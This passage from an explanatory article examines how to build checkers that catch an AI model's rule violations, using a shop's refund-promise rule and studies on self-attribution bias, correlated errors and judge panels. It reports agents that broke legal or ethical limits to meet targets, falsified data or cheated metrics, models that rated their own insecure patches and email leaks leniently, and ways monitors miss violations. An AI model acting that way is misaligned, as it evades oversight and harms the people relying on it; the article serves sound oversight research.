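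The new wording may also be stricter overall. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each prompt to assess six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the prompt, it called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, a difference of 24.2 points. Prompts that differed only in surface phrasing produced differences of up to 20.1 points.

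The prompts came in four groups of three. In every group, the third prompt gave the highest rate for five of the six models. That looks much more like an effect of stricter wording than random variation. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell whether the strict prompts caught more real harm or raised more false alarms. Either way, a team that prefers the stricter wording could use it in both the instruction and the checker.

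A separate text is worth its trouble only if it catches violations because they came from a model that followed the other text. Equivalent rewording is unlikely to do much of this. To lower the checker's miss rate on the model's violations by six points, a new wording must change at least 6% of its verdicts on them from pass to block. Among the five judges, only Gemini 3 Flash changed more than 6% of its verdicts beyond noise when all the equivalent rewrites are taken together, and nearly all of those changes would have to go in the right direction. (The rates might be higher on violations alone, which tend to be closer to the line.)

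Having two people write the texts separately may still help. In Weng and colleagues' test, annotators rejected any rewrite that changed the policy's scope, so the test excluded the differences that let one text cover another's omissions. Weng and colleagues leave to future work whether combining verdicts from several equivalent wordings would help.

Handschuh and colleagues list it as a design fault when a judge comes from the same model family as the model it judges and uses the same prompt. They advise using rules to check whatever rules can check, and a different model or a different prompt for the rest. Changing the prompt is much easier than changing the model, but they don't measure whether it helps as much, or at all.

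### A crossed experiment

No published experiment appears to vary only whether the instruction and the checker use the same words. A team with enough traffic could run one.

Two people each write the rule without seeing the other's version, which gives texts A and B. They should work from a conversation with whoever owns the policy and from examples of good and bad answers. If they started from a written sentence, that sentence would become the shared text. (Some common source is unavoidable, since both texts have to express the same policy.) The acting model then answers the same requests twice, once with A in its prompt and once with B. Staff label the answers against the policy's intent, and the checker judges every violation twice, once with each text. Nothing else changes. With invented miss rates, the result might look like this:

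| Text in the acting model's prompt | Checker uses A | Checker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 17% |
| B | 15% | 20% |

On average, the checker misses 22% of violations when its text matches the instruction's and 16% when the two differ. Using the same text therefore lets three more promises reach customers for every 50 violations.

The shop could halve the work by keeping A in the acting model's prompt and comparing only the two checkers, but the resulting seven-point difference would combine the effect of sharing with any difference in quality between the texts. Suppose B is simply the better text for a checker, so that the miss rate is 24% with A and 17% with B whichever text the acting model had. The top row of the table would look the same, even though sharing had no effect.

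Letting both texts play both roles removes this problem. A text that makes for a stricter checker lowers the miss rate in its whole column, and so lowers one matching and one differing combination equally. A text whose violations are harder to catch does the same to its whole row. Both effects cancel in

cost of sharing = (AA + BB)/2 − (AB + BA)/2

where the first letter is the instruction's text and the second the checker's. In the example, A is one point worse than B as a checker's text, and violations committed under A are three points harder to catch. Neither affects the six. The cost could also come out negative, if having the same definitions helps the checker to recognise what the acting model did wrong.

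### How many violations the experiment needs

The six points are a small difference between four uncertain percentages. With n violations per text, the standard error of the cost is

½ √((v_A + v_B)/n)

where v_A is the variance, over violations committed under A, of the difference between the checker's two verdicts on the same violation, and v_B is the same for B. If the two verdicts on a violation are unrelated, the miss rates in the table give v_A = 0.32 and v_B = 0.29.

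With 50 violations per text, the 95% interval is 6 ± 11 points, which is compatible with a large loss, no loss or a gain. An experiment this size would detect a true six-point loss only about one time in five. With 400 per text, the interval narrows to 6 ± 4 points and the experiment would detect the loss nearly nine times in ten. In practice, the two verdicts will probably agree more often than chance, since some violations are obvious under any wording, and this agreement narrows the intervals. With a correlation of 0.5, they are ± 8 and ± 3 points, so 50 violations are still too few.

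The shop's rate is 50 violations per 1,000 risky requests, so collecting 400 violations under each text takes 8,000 risky requests, each from a separate conversation and answered under both texts.

Even with 400 violations, the result applies only to these two texts. Another pair of authors might produce texts that are more alike, or one text that happens to fill a gap in the other. A general answer would require repeating the experiment with several rules and several authors. It would also help to test a paraphrase of A in both roles. If A and its paraphrase worked as well together as A and B, separate authors would be unnecessary.

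### Choosing a text from the results

To choose among the four combinations, the shop also needs to know the acting model's violation rate under each text. Suppose it is 5% with A and 4% with B.

| Instruction | Checker | Leaks per 1,000 risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 12 |
| A | B | 8.5 |
| B | A | 6 |
| B | B | 8 |

Instructing with B and checking with A is best. Using B for both makes the instruction and the checker more likely to fail together, but it still leaks slightly less than instructing with A and checking with B, because B is the better instruction.

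False alarms could change which option is better, so the checker should also judge the acceptable drafts with each text. An answer that fits one text may look like a breach of the other. If separate texts led the checker to block another 2% of the shop's 950 acceptable drafts, the shop would hold up 19 good answers to stop about three promises.

A shop that can't collect 800 violations can still use a second text. Knight and Leveson mention a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues used two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically that they were consistent. This let them find and repair faults in the specifications before anyone wrote the programs. The shop can do a rougher check by running its checker with A and with B on the same few hundred drafts and reading every draft on which the verdicts differ. Each disagreement comes from either an unreliable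 verdict or unclear or incomplete wording in one text. Staff can correct the wording and give the improved sentence to both layers. This comparison won't catch drafts that offer store credit if neither author thought of them, so someone who wrote neither text should also read a sample of the drafts that passed under both.

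## Using the same model as its own checker

The cheapest checker is the model the shop already has. The software can ask the acting model whether its own draft answer breaks the refund rule. It can tell the model in the original prompt to write an answer and grade it in the same turn, or ask about the answer in a later turn of the same conversation. It can also open a new conversation and paste in the rule, the customer's message and the draft, so that the model reads the draft as someone else's text.

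Asking the model to check its output in a follow-up question is easy to build and takes little extra computation, because the provider can reuse the work already done on the conversation. But models tend to judge text more leniently when it appears in their own turn, so the same model may give a different verdict when the text appears elsewhere.

### One patch in three arrangements

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this leniency in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one coding test, a model received a real problem report from a software project and the relevant code, then wrote a patch. The project's tests determined whether the patch worked. The model also rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale under each of the three arrangements.

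To compare the ratings, Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one working patch and one broken patch at random. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave the working one the higher rating, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always rates working patches higher scores 1. These are the results for GPT-5 rating its own patches:

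| Where GPT-5 rated the patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 |
| Later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same turn | 0.89 |

The model ranks a broken patch above a working one in about one pair out of a hundred at 0.99, and in about eleven at 0.89. The ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working patches, so the two groups became harder to tell apart. Changing the passing score can't restore the lost separation, though a builder could have compensated by raising it if all the ratings had risen equally.

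In another coding test, the researchers planted code comments that appeared to come from the maintainers and encouraged unsafe practices, such as database queries that an attacker could hijack. They kept only the cases where the model had followed the comment and written an insecure patch, then asked the model whether to approve it. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work. Every patch was insecure, so every approval was a miss. If the same ratio held at the shop, a checker that missed 4 of the 50 promises in a fresh context would miss 20 when asked in the original conversation.

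The computer-use tests produced some extreme reversals. In one simulation, an assistant that handled company email could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Models also shifted their ratings in a set of 200 prepared situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, even though they hadn't taken the actions themselves.

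All ten models showed the bias on some tasks but not all, and it was less consistent for essays and multiple-choice questions. The tasks were short, the prompts were simple and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in a long session with a current agent.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference to its ratings. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues told models that they had written the patch themselves, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other. Placing the patch in the assistant's turn, the part of a conversation reserved for the model's own words, did shift the ratings.

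Opening a new session isn't enough to make a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues created the later-turn setup by inserting a stored patch into a conversation as though the model had just written it. A shop would recreate that setup if it opened a new session but replayed the chat log with its original role labels, which mark the draft as the model's own. To avoid this, the shop has to put the draft inside a user message.

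A model usually inflates its ratings only when it also wrote the text itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as Sonnet's earlier work. Across pairs of models, ratings were inflated mostly when a model rated its own text.

An ordinary test can miss this problem because developers often use a fixed set of examples from people or other models. These examples won't trigger most of the leniency, even if the follow-up question is the same as in the live product. The developers may measure an AUROC of 0.99, choose a threshold to suit it, and then release a checker whose AUROC is 0.92 on the model's own work.

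The measurement procedure described earlier already tests the checker on the acting model's own violations. A shop that plans to use a follow-up question as its checker also needs to ask about each promise in its original conversation. If it pastes the 50 promises into new conversations, it will measure a fresh-context checker and probably underestimate how many the follow-up question would miss.

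Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating a patch's security risk, and found no consistent effect on the bias. The bias weakened in some cases, possibly because long reasoning made the conversation less like the one that had produced the patch.

### Errors that a model corrects only for others

A model that overlooks an error in its own turn may still have the knowledge to correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but left the same statement alone in its own answer. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

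blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of errors in its own answer.

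Nobody asked these models to check anything, so this figure isn't a checker's miss rate. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit it, with or without a copy of the claim in a user message, a tool's output or a memory entry. Models explicitly rejected the claim more often when there was a copy, by 23 to 93 percentage points, in ten of twelve combinations of model and task. In the other two, the models already rejected at least two thirds of the errors without a copy.

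Repeating a claim also draws the model's attention to it. For one model, Chen and colleagues separated this effect from that of the role label by first marking off the repeated claim with brackets or tags. Both the marking and the label contributed to the increase. When a checker receives a whole draft, no claim is singled out, so the gain from a fresh context may be smaller.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows a model correcting itself. Retraining a small model on 5,306 examples with many such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot. This is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' result on longer reasoning, because a model can recover well from a mistake mid-calculation and still overrate its finished work.

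### Tasks where the original conversation did little harm

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found little difference between a model reviewing its work in the original session and in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 items it had written, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, after Song had added 150 errors to them. It found 28.3% of the errors in the original session and 27.1% in a fresh one. The F1 scores, which also account for false alarms, were 27.1 and 28.6, and the difference was not significant. A second review in the original session, with the first one still visible, had a lower F1 score of 21.7.

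The fresh session may have helped so little because the errors were planted rather than the model's own. Khullar and colleagues found that models were lenient mostly when judging their own work. The data is also weak. Song excluded one same-session run because its records couldn't be verified, and including it would have made the fresh session's advantage significant.

Models also seem willing to accept specific corrections to their own work. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) showed four mid-tier models drafts that had broken simple instructions, such as to write entirely in capitals, along with edits that a program had confirmed fixed a fault. The models rejected 15.3% of these edits to their own drafts, while other models judging the same drafts in fresh conversations rejected 20.4%. The difference wasn't significant,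 and some of the other models were much stricter than others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. Still, if a separate checker points to the sentence that promises a refund, the acting model may well be able to fix it in the original conversation.

### Knowing a rule and breaking it

A model that breaks a rule may still be able to state it. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their safety rules for 45 categories of request, then tested whether they followed them. Across 47,496 observations, the average agreement between stated rule and behaviour ranged from about 25% for Llama 3.3 70B to 80% for o4-mini. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would refuse all religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism.

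Some of these gaps may come from the questionnaire, which demanded precise, testable rules. Mittal acknowledges that this may have pushed models towards more absolute commitments than they would otherwise make. The 80% figure for o4-mini excludes the 13 of 45 categories for which it gave no usable rule. The audit shows models breaking rules they had stated, but it doesn't test whether they would recognise the breach, because Mittal didn't ask them to judge their own answers.

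Li and colleagues tested this with the agents that had broken legal or ethical limits to meet performance targets. In a separate call, they gave each model the record of its own run and a scoring guide. A panel of language-model judges had counted 298 runs by eleven models as violations, and the models recognised 247 of their own (83%). The rate ranged from 61% for gpt-oss-20b to 96% for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview.

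These figures imply a conditional miss rate of 17% for a same-model checker in a fresh context, and between 4% and 39% for individual models. So an inability to recognise violations doesn't explain most of them. The model probably did better as a judge because, unlike the agent, it had no target to meet. A fresh context can therefore remove some of the pressure that led to the violation, as well as the model's leniency towards its own turn.

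The 17% may be too favourable for two reasons. The judge had a scoring guide that classed putting the target ahead of the limits as a violation and gave examples, which the agent hadn't seen. Also, the labels came from language models, so any violation that most of the panel overlooked is missing from the 298.

### What a fresh context can't repair

When a model gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, a fresh copy doesn't know it either. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally in mathematics and factual answers, and showed them to the same models as someone else's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Li and colleagues' much higher figure comes from agents that falsified data or cheated on a metric, which a model can recognise as wrong without knowing anything new.

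Repeated checks help only if the verdicts vary. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review found 27.1% on average. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined errors that don't vary. Models answered each trivia or science question sixteen times, and the study singled out the wrong answers that had the same meaning every time. Larger models made these consistent errors about as often as smaller ones, or slightly more often, but made far fewer errors that varied between attempts.

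Tan and colleagues then asked four models whether their own answers were true. The models' judgments had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 when the errors varied between attempts, but only 0.53 to 0.75 when the errors were consistent. Looking for disagreement between repeated answers did no better than chance on the consistent errors, because the answers agreed. The same may apply to interpretations of a rule. If the shop's model always reads "The money should be back by Friday" as a forecast, ten fresh copies will probably all pass the sentence.

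A model may still be somewhat lenient toward its own work when it checks that work in a fresh context. Four of the models that Li and colleagues tested also served as judges. In separate calls, three of them found violations in their own runs 2.5 to 5 percentage points less often than the other judges did. Two of these three, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, were stricter than the other judges on other models' runs, so general leniency doesn't explain their results. The fourth model, Claude Opus 4.7, had no violations to overlook. A model may prefer text that resembles its own, or it may apply the same view of what is acceptable when it acts and when it judges.

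The shop can estimate how much a fresh context would help by running its model on the 50 promises several times in the original conversation and several times in a fresh context, with the same drafts in a user message. Suppose the model misses an average of 20 in the original conversation and 12 in the fresh context. The fresh context then prevents 8 leaks. To catch the other 12, the shop will need to change the rule, the evidence given to the checker or the checking model. It should also run the acceptable drafts both ways, in case the fresh context makes the model stricter about everything.

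## Taking the checker from another model family

In the last example, a fresh copy of the acting model still missed 12 of the shop's 50 promises. A common next step is to take the checker from another model family, which mostly means buying it from another developer. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for people who oversee AI systems, recommends judges with "meaningfully different training lineages", alongside human review and fixed rules. The idea is that companies train their models differently and on different data, so one company's model should catch what another's gets wrong.

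Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Using a checker from another family usually reduces the overlap a little, but a less accurate checker can cancel that gain.

### How often models pick the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

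Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors more often than two average models, by about 13 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face. So if the shop pairs two of the best models available, they may be especially likely to make the same mistakes.

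Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than from how companies build models. Question writers often include one tempting wrong option, which people would also pick more than a third of the time. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and the leaderboard will count this as a shared error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

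Different brand names don't guarantee different models. On Helm, a Google model called text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the models.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the checker's miss rate. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and passes any answer that matches its own. If it also misses half of the questions the acting model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option on 60% of those, it passes 30% of the acting model's errors.

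### Judges that resemble the model they judge

More often, a checker reads an answer and decides whether it is right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour models that resemble them. Two good models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers compared the observed agreement with what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

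similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

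Nine open models then judged 39 models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The relationship remained when the researchers adjusted for the answering model's accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

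Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which fits the effect of accuracy seen on the leaderboards.

The strongest evidence for changing families comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), in which 37 open models checked one another's answers to mathematical, logical and factual questions. The researchers measured a checker's benefit as the accuracy of the answers it passes minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that pass are right, the checker has added 15 percentage points. On average, checkers from another family added the most, checkers from the same family added less, and models checking themselves added the least.

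Lu and colleagues also recorded the share of wrong answers that each checker accepted (the conditional miss rate). Models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families.

These comparisons may overstate the value of using a checker from another developer. Lu and colleagues count a developer's base models and its post-trained models as separate families, so some of their cross-family pairs come from one company. A strong model that checks other families also checks many answers from weak models, and those answers contain more errors to remove.

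Across 108 pairings of models from different families, a checker tended to accept more wrong answers when its own written solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. Family therefore seems to be only a rough guide to how similar two models are. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports, for example, that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. In that study, a second model helped most when one model tended to withhold a verdict and the other tended to give one, though this finding is based on only six combinations.

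Using a checker other than the acting model may matter more than using one from a different family. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of model family more directly by having pairs of models judge the same fixed claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and counting how often both accepted a false one. They used five sets of claims and 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, drawn from five families.

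For the family comparison, the verdicts came from probes trained on each model's activations, not from its written answers. A mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims. A logistic probe is a standard statistical classifier trained on the same activations.

| Type of probe | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
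| Mass-mean | False claims that both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic | False claims that both accept | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The correlation fell with both probes, but joint acceptance of false claims barely changed, and with logistic probes it rose slightly.

This is partly because two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in the cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the correlation still fell, but by less. Joint acceptance was then the same within and across families with logistic probes (8.4%) and about a percentage point lower across families with mass-mean probes. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size.

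Joint acceptance varied far more across pairs of models and sets of claims, from 0.5% to 29%. A builder would learn more by testing a pair on the relevant task than by looking up who made the models.

### Why accuracy can matter more than family

The formula for joint failure shows why a lower correlation can make so little difference. Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. If their errors were independent, both models would accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4.0% of these claims. The correlation adds 0.36 × 0.16 = 5.8%, for a total of 9.8%. The table shows what happens when a builder replaces the second model.

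| Second model | Its error rate | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Other family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, half the errors | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Other family, less accurate | 26% | 0.26 | 9.8% |

Halving the second model's error rate helps about twice as much as changing family. If the model from the other family is wrong 26% of the time instead of 20%, the benefit of the lower correlation disappears.

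Gorbett and colleagues saw the effect of accuracy when they compared mass-mean probes with the models' written verdicts. After they matched how often the two methods classified claims as true, joint acceptance of false claims was 13.3% for the written verdicts and 9.1% for the probes. The part expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

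Correlation matters more when violations are rare. In the earlier example where staff wrote a rule-breaking draft for each of 1,000 requests, the two layers failed together on about 22, when only 5 joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. Reducing the correlation by the same proportion as in the table, from 0.27 to 0.19, would leave about 18 joint failures. Halving the checker's error rate without changing the correlation would leave about 15, so improving accuracy still helps more, but by a smaller margin.

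Hossain and colleagues tested newer models. They asked six leading commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and five small open models to choose the better of two responses. On a general benchmark, the average error correlation between commercial models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. For pairs of a commercial model and a small open one, it was 0.07.

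That apparently large gain in independence would reduce joint failures only slightly, because the small models were wrong on 34% of the pairs of responses and the commercial ones on 11%. With those averages, the formula gives joint failure on about 5.3% of the pairs for two commercial judges and 4.8% for a commercial judge with a small one. On another 29% of the pairs, the small judge would be wrong and the commercial judge right, compared with about 6% for a second commercial judge, so the builder would get nearly five times as many mistaken objections.

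The trade-off was better on a safety benchmark, where the commercial models were right 68% of the time and the small ones 65%. The correlation was again lower for mixed pairs, at 0.17 compared with 0.42 for pairs of commercial models. By the same calculation, adding a small judge instead of a second commercial one would reduce joint failures from about 19% to 15%.

### What a panel of judges is worth

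A builder might instead ask models from several families to vote. The usual way to describe how much their errors overlap is the effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

Here k is the number of judges. The panel counts as k votes if the judges' errors are uncorrelated, and as one vote if their errors are identical.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

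All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But the judges also shared a tendency to see contradictions where most people didn't, which accounted for about half of the wrong answers on the pairs that all nine got wrong.

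The correlation was about 0.44 for each of the two same-family pairs, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 votes, less than the original nine had been worth. But two same-family pairs are too few to estimate the effect of family precisely.

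Other studies found a larger effect. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to label products for online shops, which were together worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and adding a family contributed more than adding a prompt. In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), nine voters drawn from several models answered 91.9% of legal questions correctly, compared with 87.2% for one model voting under three prompts. Some of that gain may come from having more voters or better models.

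In Hossain and colleagues' tests of small open judges, the errors of one model under two prompts were less correlated than those of different models on one benchmark, by 0.08. On another benchmark, they were more correlated, by 0.19. A builder therefore can't assume that changing the model always reduces error correlation more than changing the prompt, or the reverse.

Effective votes also don't show how often all the judges fail at once, which is what matters if a single objection is enough to block a draft. Error rates and pairwise correlations (φ) determine that joint failure rate exactly for two judges, but not for three or more. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. A team with several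 checkers should therefore count the violations that all of them miss.

### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring joint failure normally requires people to label the cases. Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some shared errors without labels, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. For example, a model might separately judge the claims "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If it accepts both, one of its judgments is wrong. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim.

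Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so someone who can't do the arithmetic can still tell from the contradiction that both are wrong. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Its answers are consistent, so that person can't tell them from correct answers. They can therefore establish only that both models accept the false claim in at least 6% of pairs, while the true rate is 10%.

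Contradictions reveal a varying share of real models' joint errors. The method looks most effective for models that tend to say yes to everything, because they often accept both claims. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that tendency, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the joint errors in written verdicts, depending on the set of claims. Models that have learned to answer such pairs consistently may contradict themselves very rarely and still share many errors, so a minimum near zero doesn't show that joint errors are rare. Without labels, the method also gives no useful maximum, since two models may be wrong about everything they agree on.

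The shop could try this with two candidate checkers by asking each, in separate prompts, whether a draft commits the shop to a payment and whether it leaves the shop free to refuse one. If both checkers answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But the shop's main worry is a draft like "The money should be back by Friday". If both checkers treat it as a forecast, they will consistently answer that it makes no commitment, and the test will reveal nothing. The test also fails for drafts so vague that neither statement is clearly true.

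### From factual claims to broken rules

None of these studies measures how often a checker misses an acting model's violations of a written rule. Most ask two models the same question and compare their mistakes. At the shop, the acting model writes to a customer who wants money, while the checker only judges the result. Li and colleagues' agents recognised most of their own violations afterwards, so lack of knowledge often isn't the cause. If the acting model breaks the rule mainly because the customer pressures it, it may share fewer errors with the checker than two models answering the same factual question would share with each other.

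Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing, which they didn't test. Models from different companies may also read an unclear rule the same way.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) is closer to the shop's situation, because its models apply a written policy. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 judged posts under the moderation rules of the social network Bluesky. On posts that moderators had acted on, their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When they gave the same verdict, they tended to cite the same rules. Their disagreements were often over posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen considered safe. The agreement score includes verdicts that both models got right, so it doesn't measure how many errors they share.

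Karne's study of harmful requests did test checkers on an acting model's mistakes. The four text guards did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, even though none of them came from Gemma's developer, Google. Using guards from other companies clearly didn't make the layers independent. But Karne had no Google guard for comparison, so the study can't show whether a guard from Gemma's own family would have done worse. The study is also less close to rule enforcement than the tests in the next section, in which judges from different vendors check agents' actions.

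A research team could isolate the effect of family with the crossed design described earlier for rule texts. It would take two acting models and two checkers, one of each from families X and Y, and test both checkers on both models' violations:

cost of sharing a family = (XX + YY)/2 − (XY + YX)/2

Each pair of letters stands for a miss rate, with the acting model's family first. If one checker is better overall, or one model's violations are harder to catch, that difference cancels out.

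A shop that only needs to choose a checker can skip this and run the candidates on the same 50 promises and the same acceptable drafts. Suppose the fresh copy misses 12 promises, a model from another developer misses 10, and a stronger model from the acting model's developer misses 7. If their false alarms are similar, the stronger model looks like the best choice despite its family. The shop should still collect more violations before relying on that ranking. Even if the stronger model catches five of the copy's 12 misses and adds none of its own, two equally good checkers would produce a result that one-sided by chance about one time in sixteen.

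## Adding a layer that fails for different reasons

The stronger model in the last example still missed 7 of the shop's 50 promises. All the checkers considered for the shop so far are language models that read the draft, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The shop could instead add a checker that works differently, such as a program with fixed rules, or one that has information the draft doesn't contain.

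### Fixed rules beside model judges

Yang's study, which supplied the layer count used earlier, tests a program with fixed rules alongside four language models, three of them Claude models and the fourth GPT-5.5. Each judged the text of 1,119 labelled actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Of these actions, 560 are dangerous enough that a checker should block them. The program applies 174 rules, each of which looks for a particular pattern of characters.

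Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action in about 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2% (29 of 560). The rules alone missed 13.4%. If their errors were independent of those of one of these judges, the rules and that judge would both miss the same action in 1.4% of cases, and this happened in 1.3% (7 of 560). Replacing the second judge with the slightly less accurate rules therefore cut the joint misses from 29 to 7.

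Two independent layers score 2 on the layer count. Any two judges scored about 1.2 to 1.4, and the rules with one judge scored about 1.9 to 2.1. These figures count an action as missed if a checker referred it to a person instead of blocking it. By that measure, all four judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, while the rules with one judge missed 7 to 14.

Using a judge from a different developer made no clear difference. GPT-5.5 overlapped slightly less with the Claude judges than the Claude judges did with each other, but Yang had only an old set of GPT-5.5 verdicts, collected under different conditions. A DeepSeek judge's verdicts were properly recorded, and pairing it with each of the other four judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models.

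Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Before collecting the new verdicts, Yang set a test based on the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules also miss, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules catch. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the test required the whole 90% interval to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5, which missed only two actions together, ran from 0.31 to 10.02.

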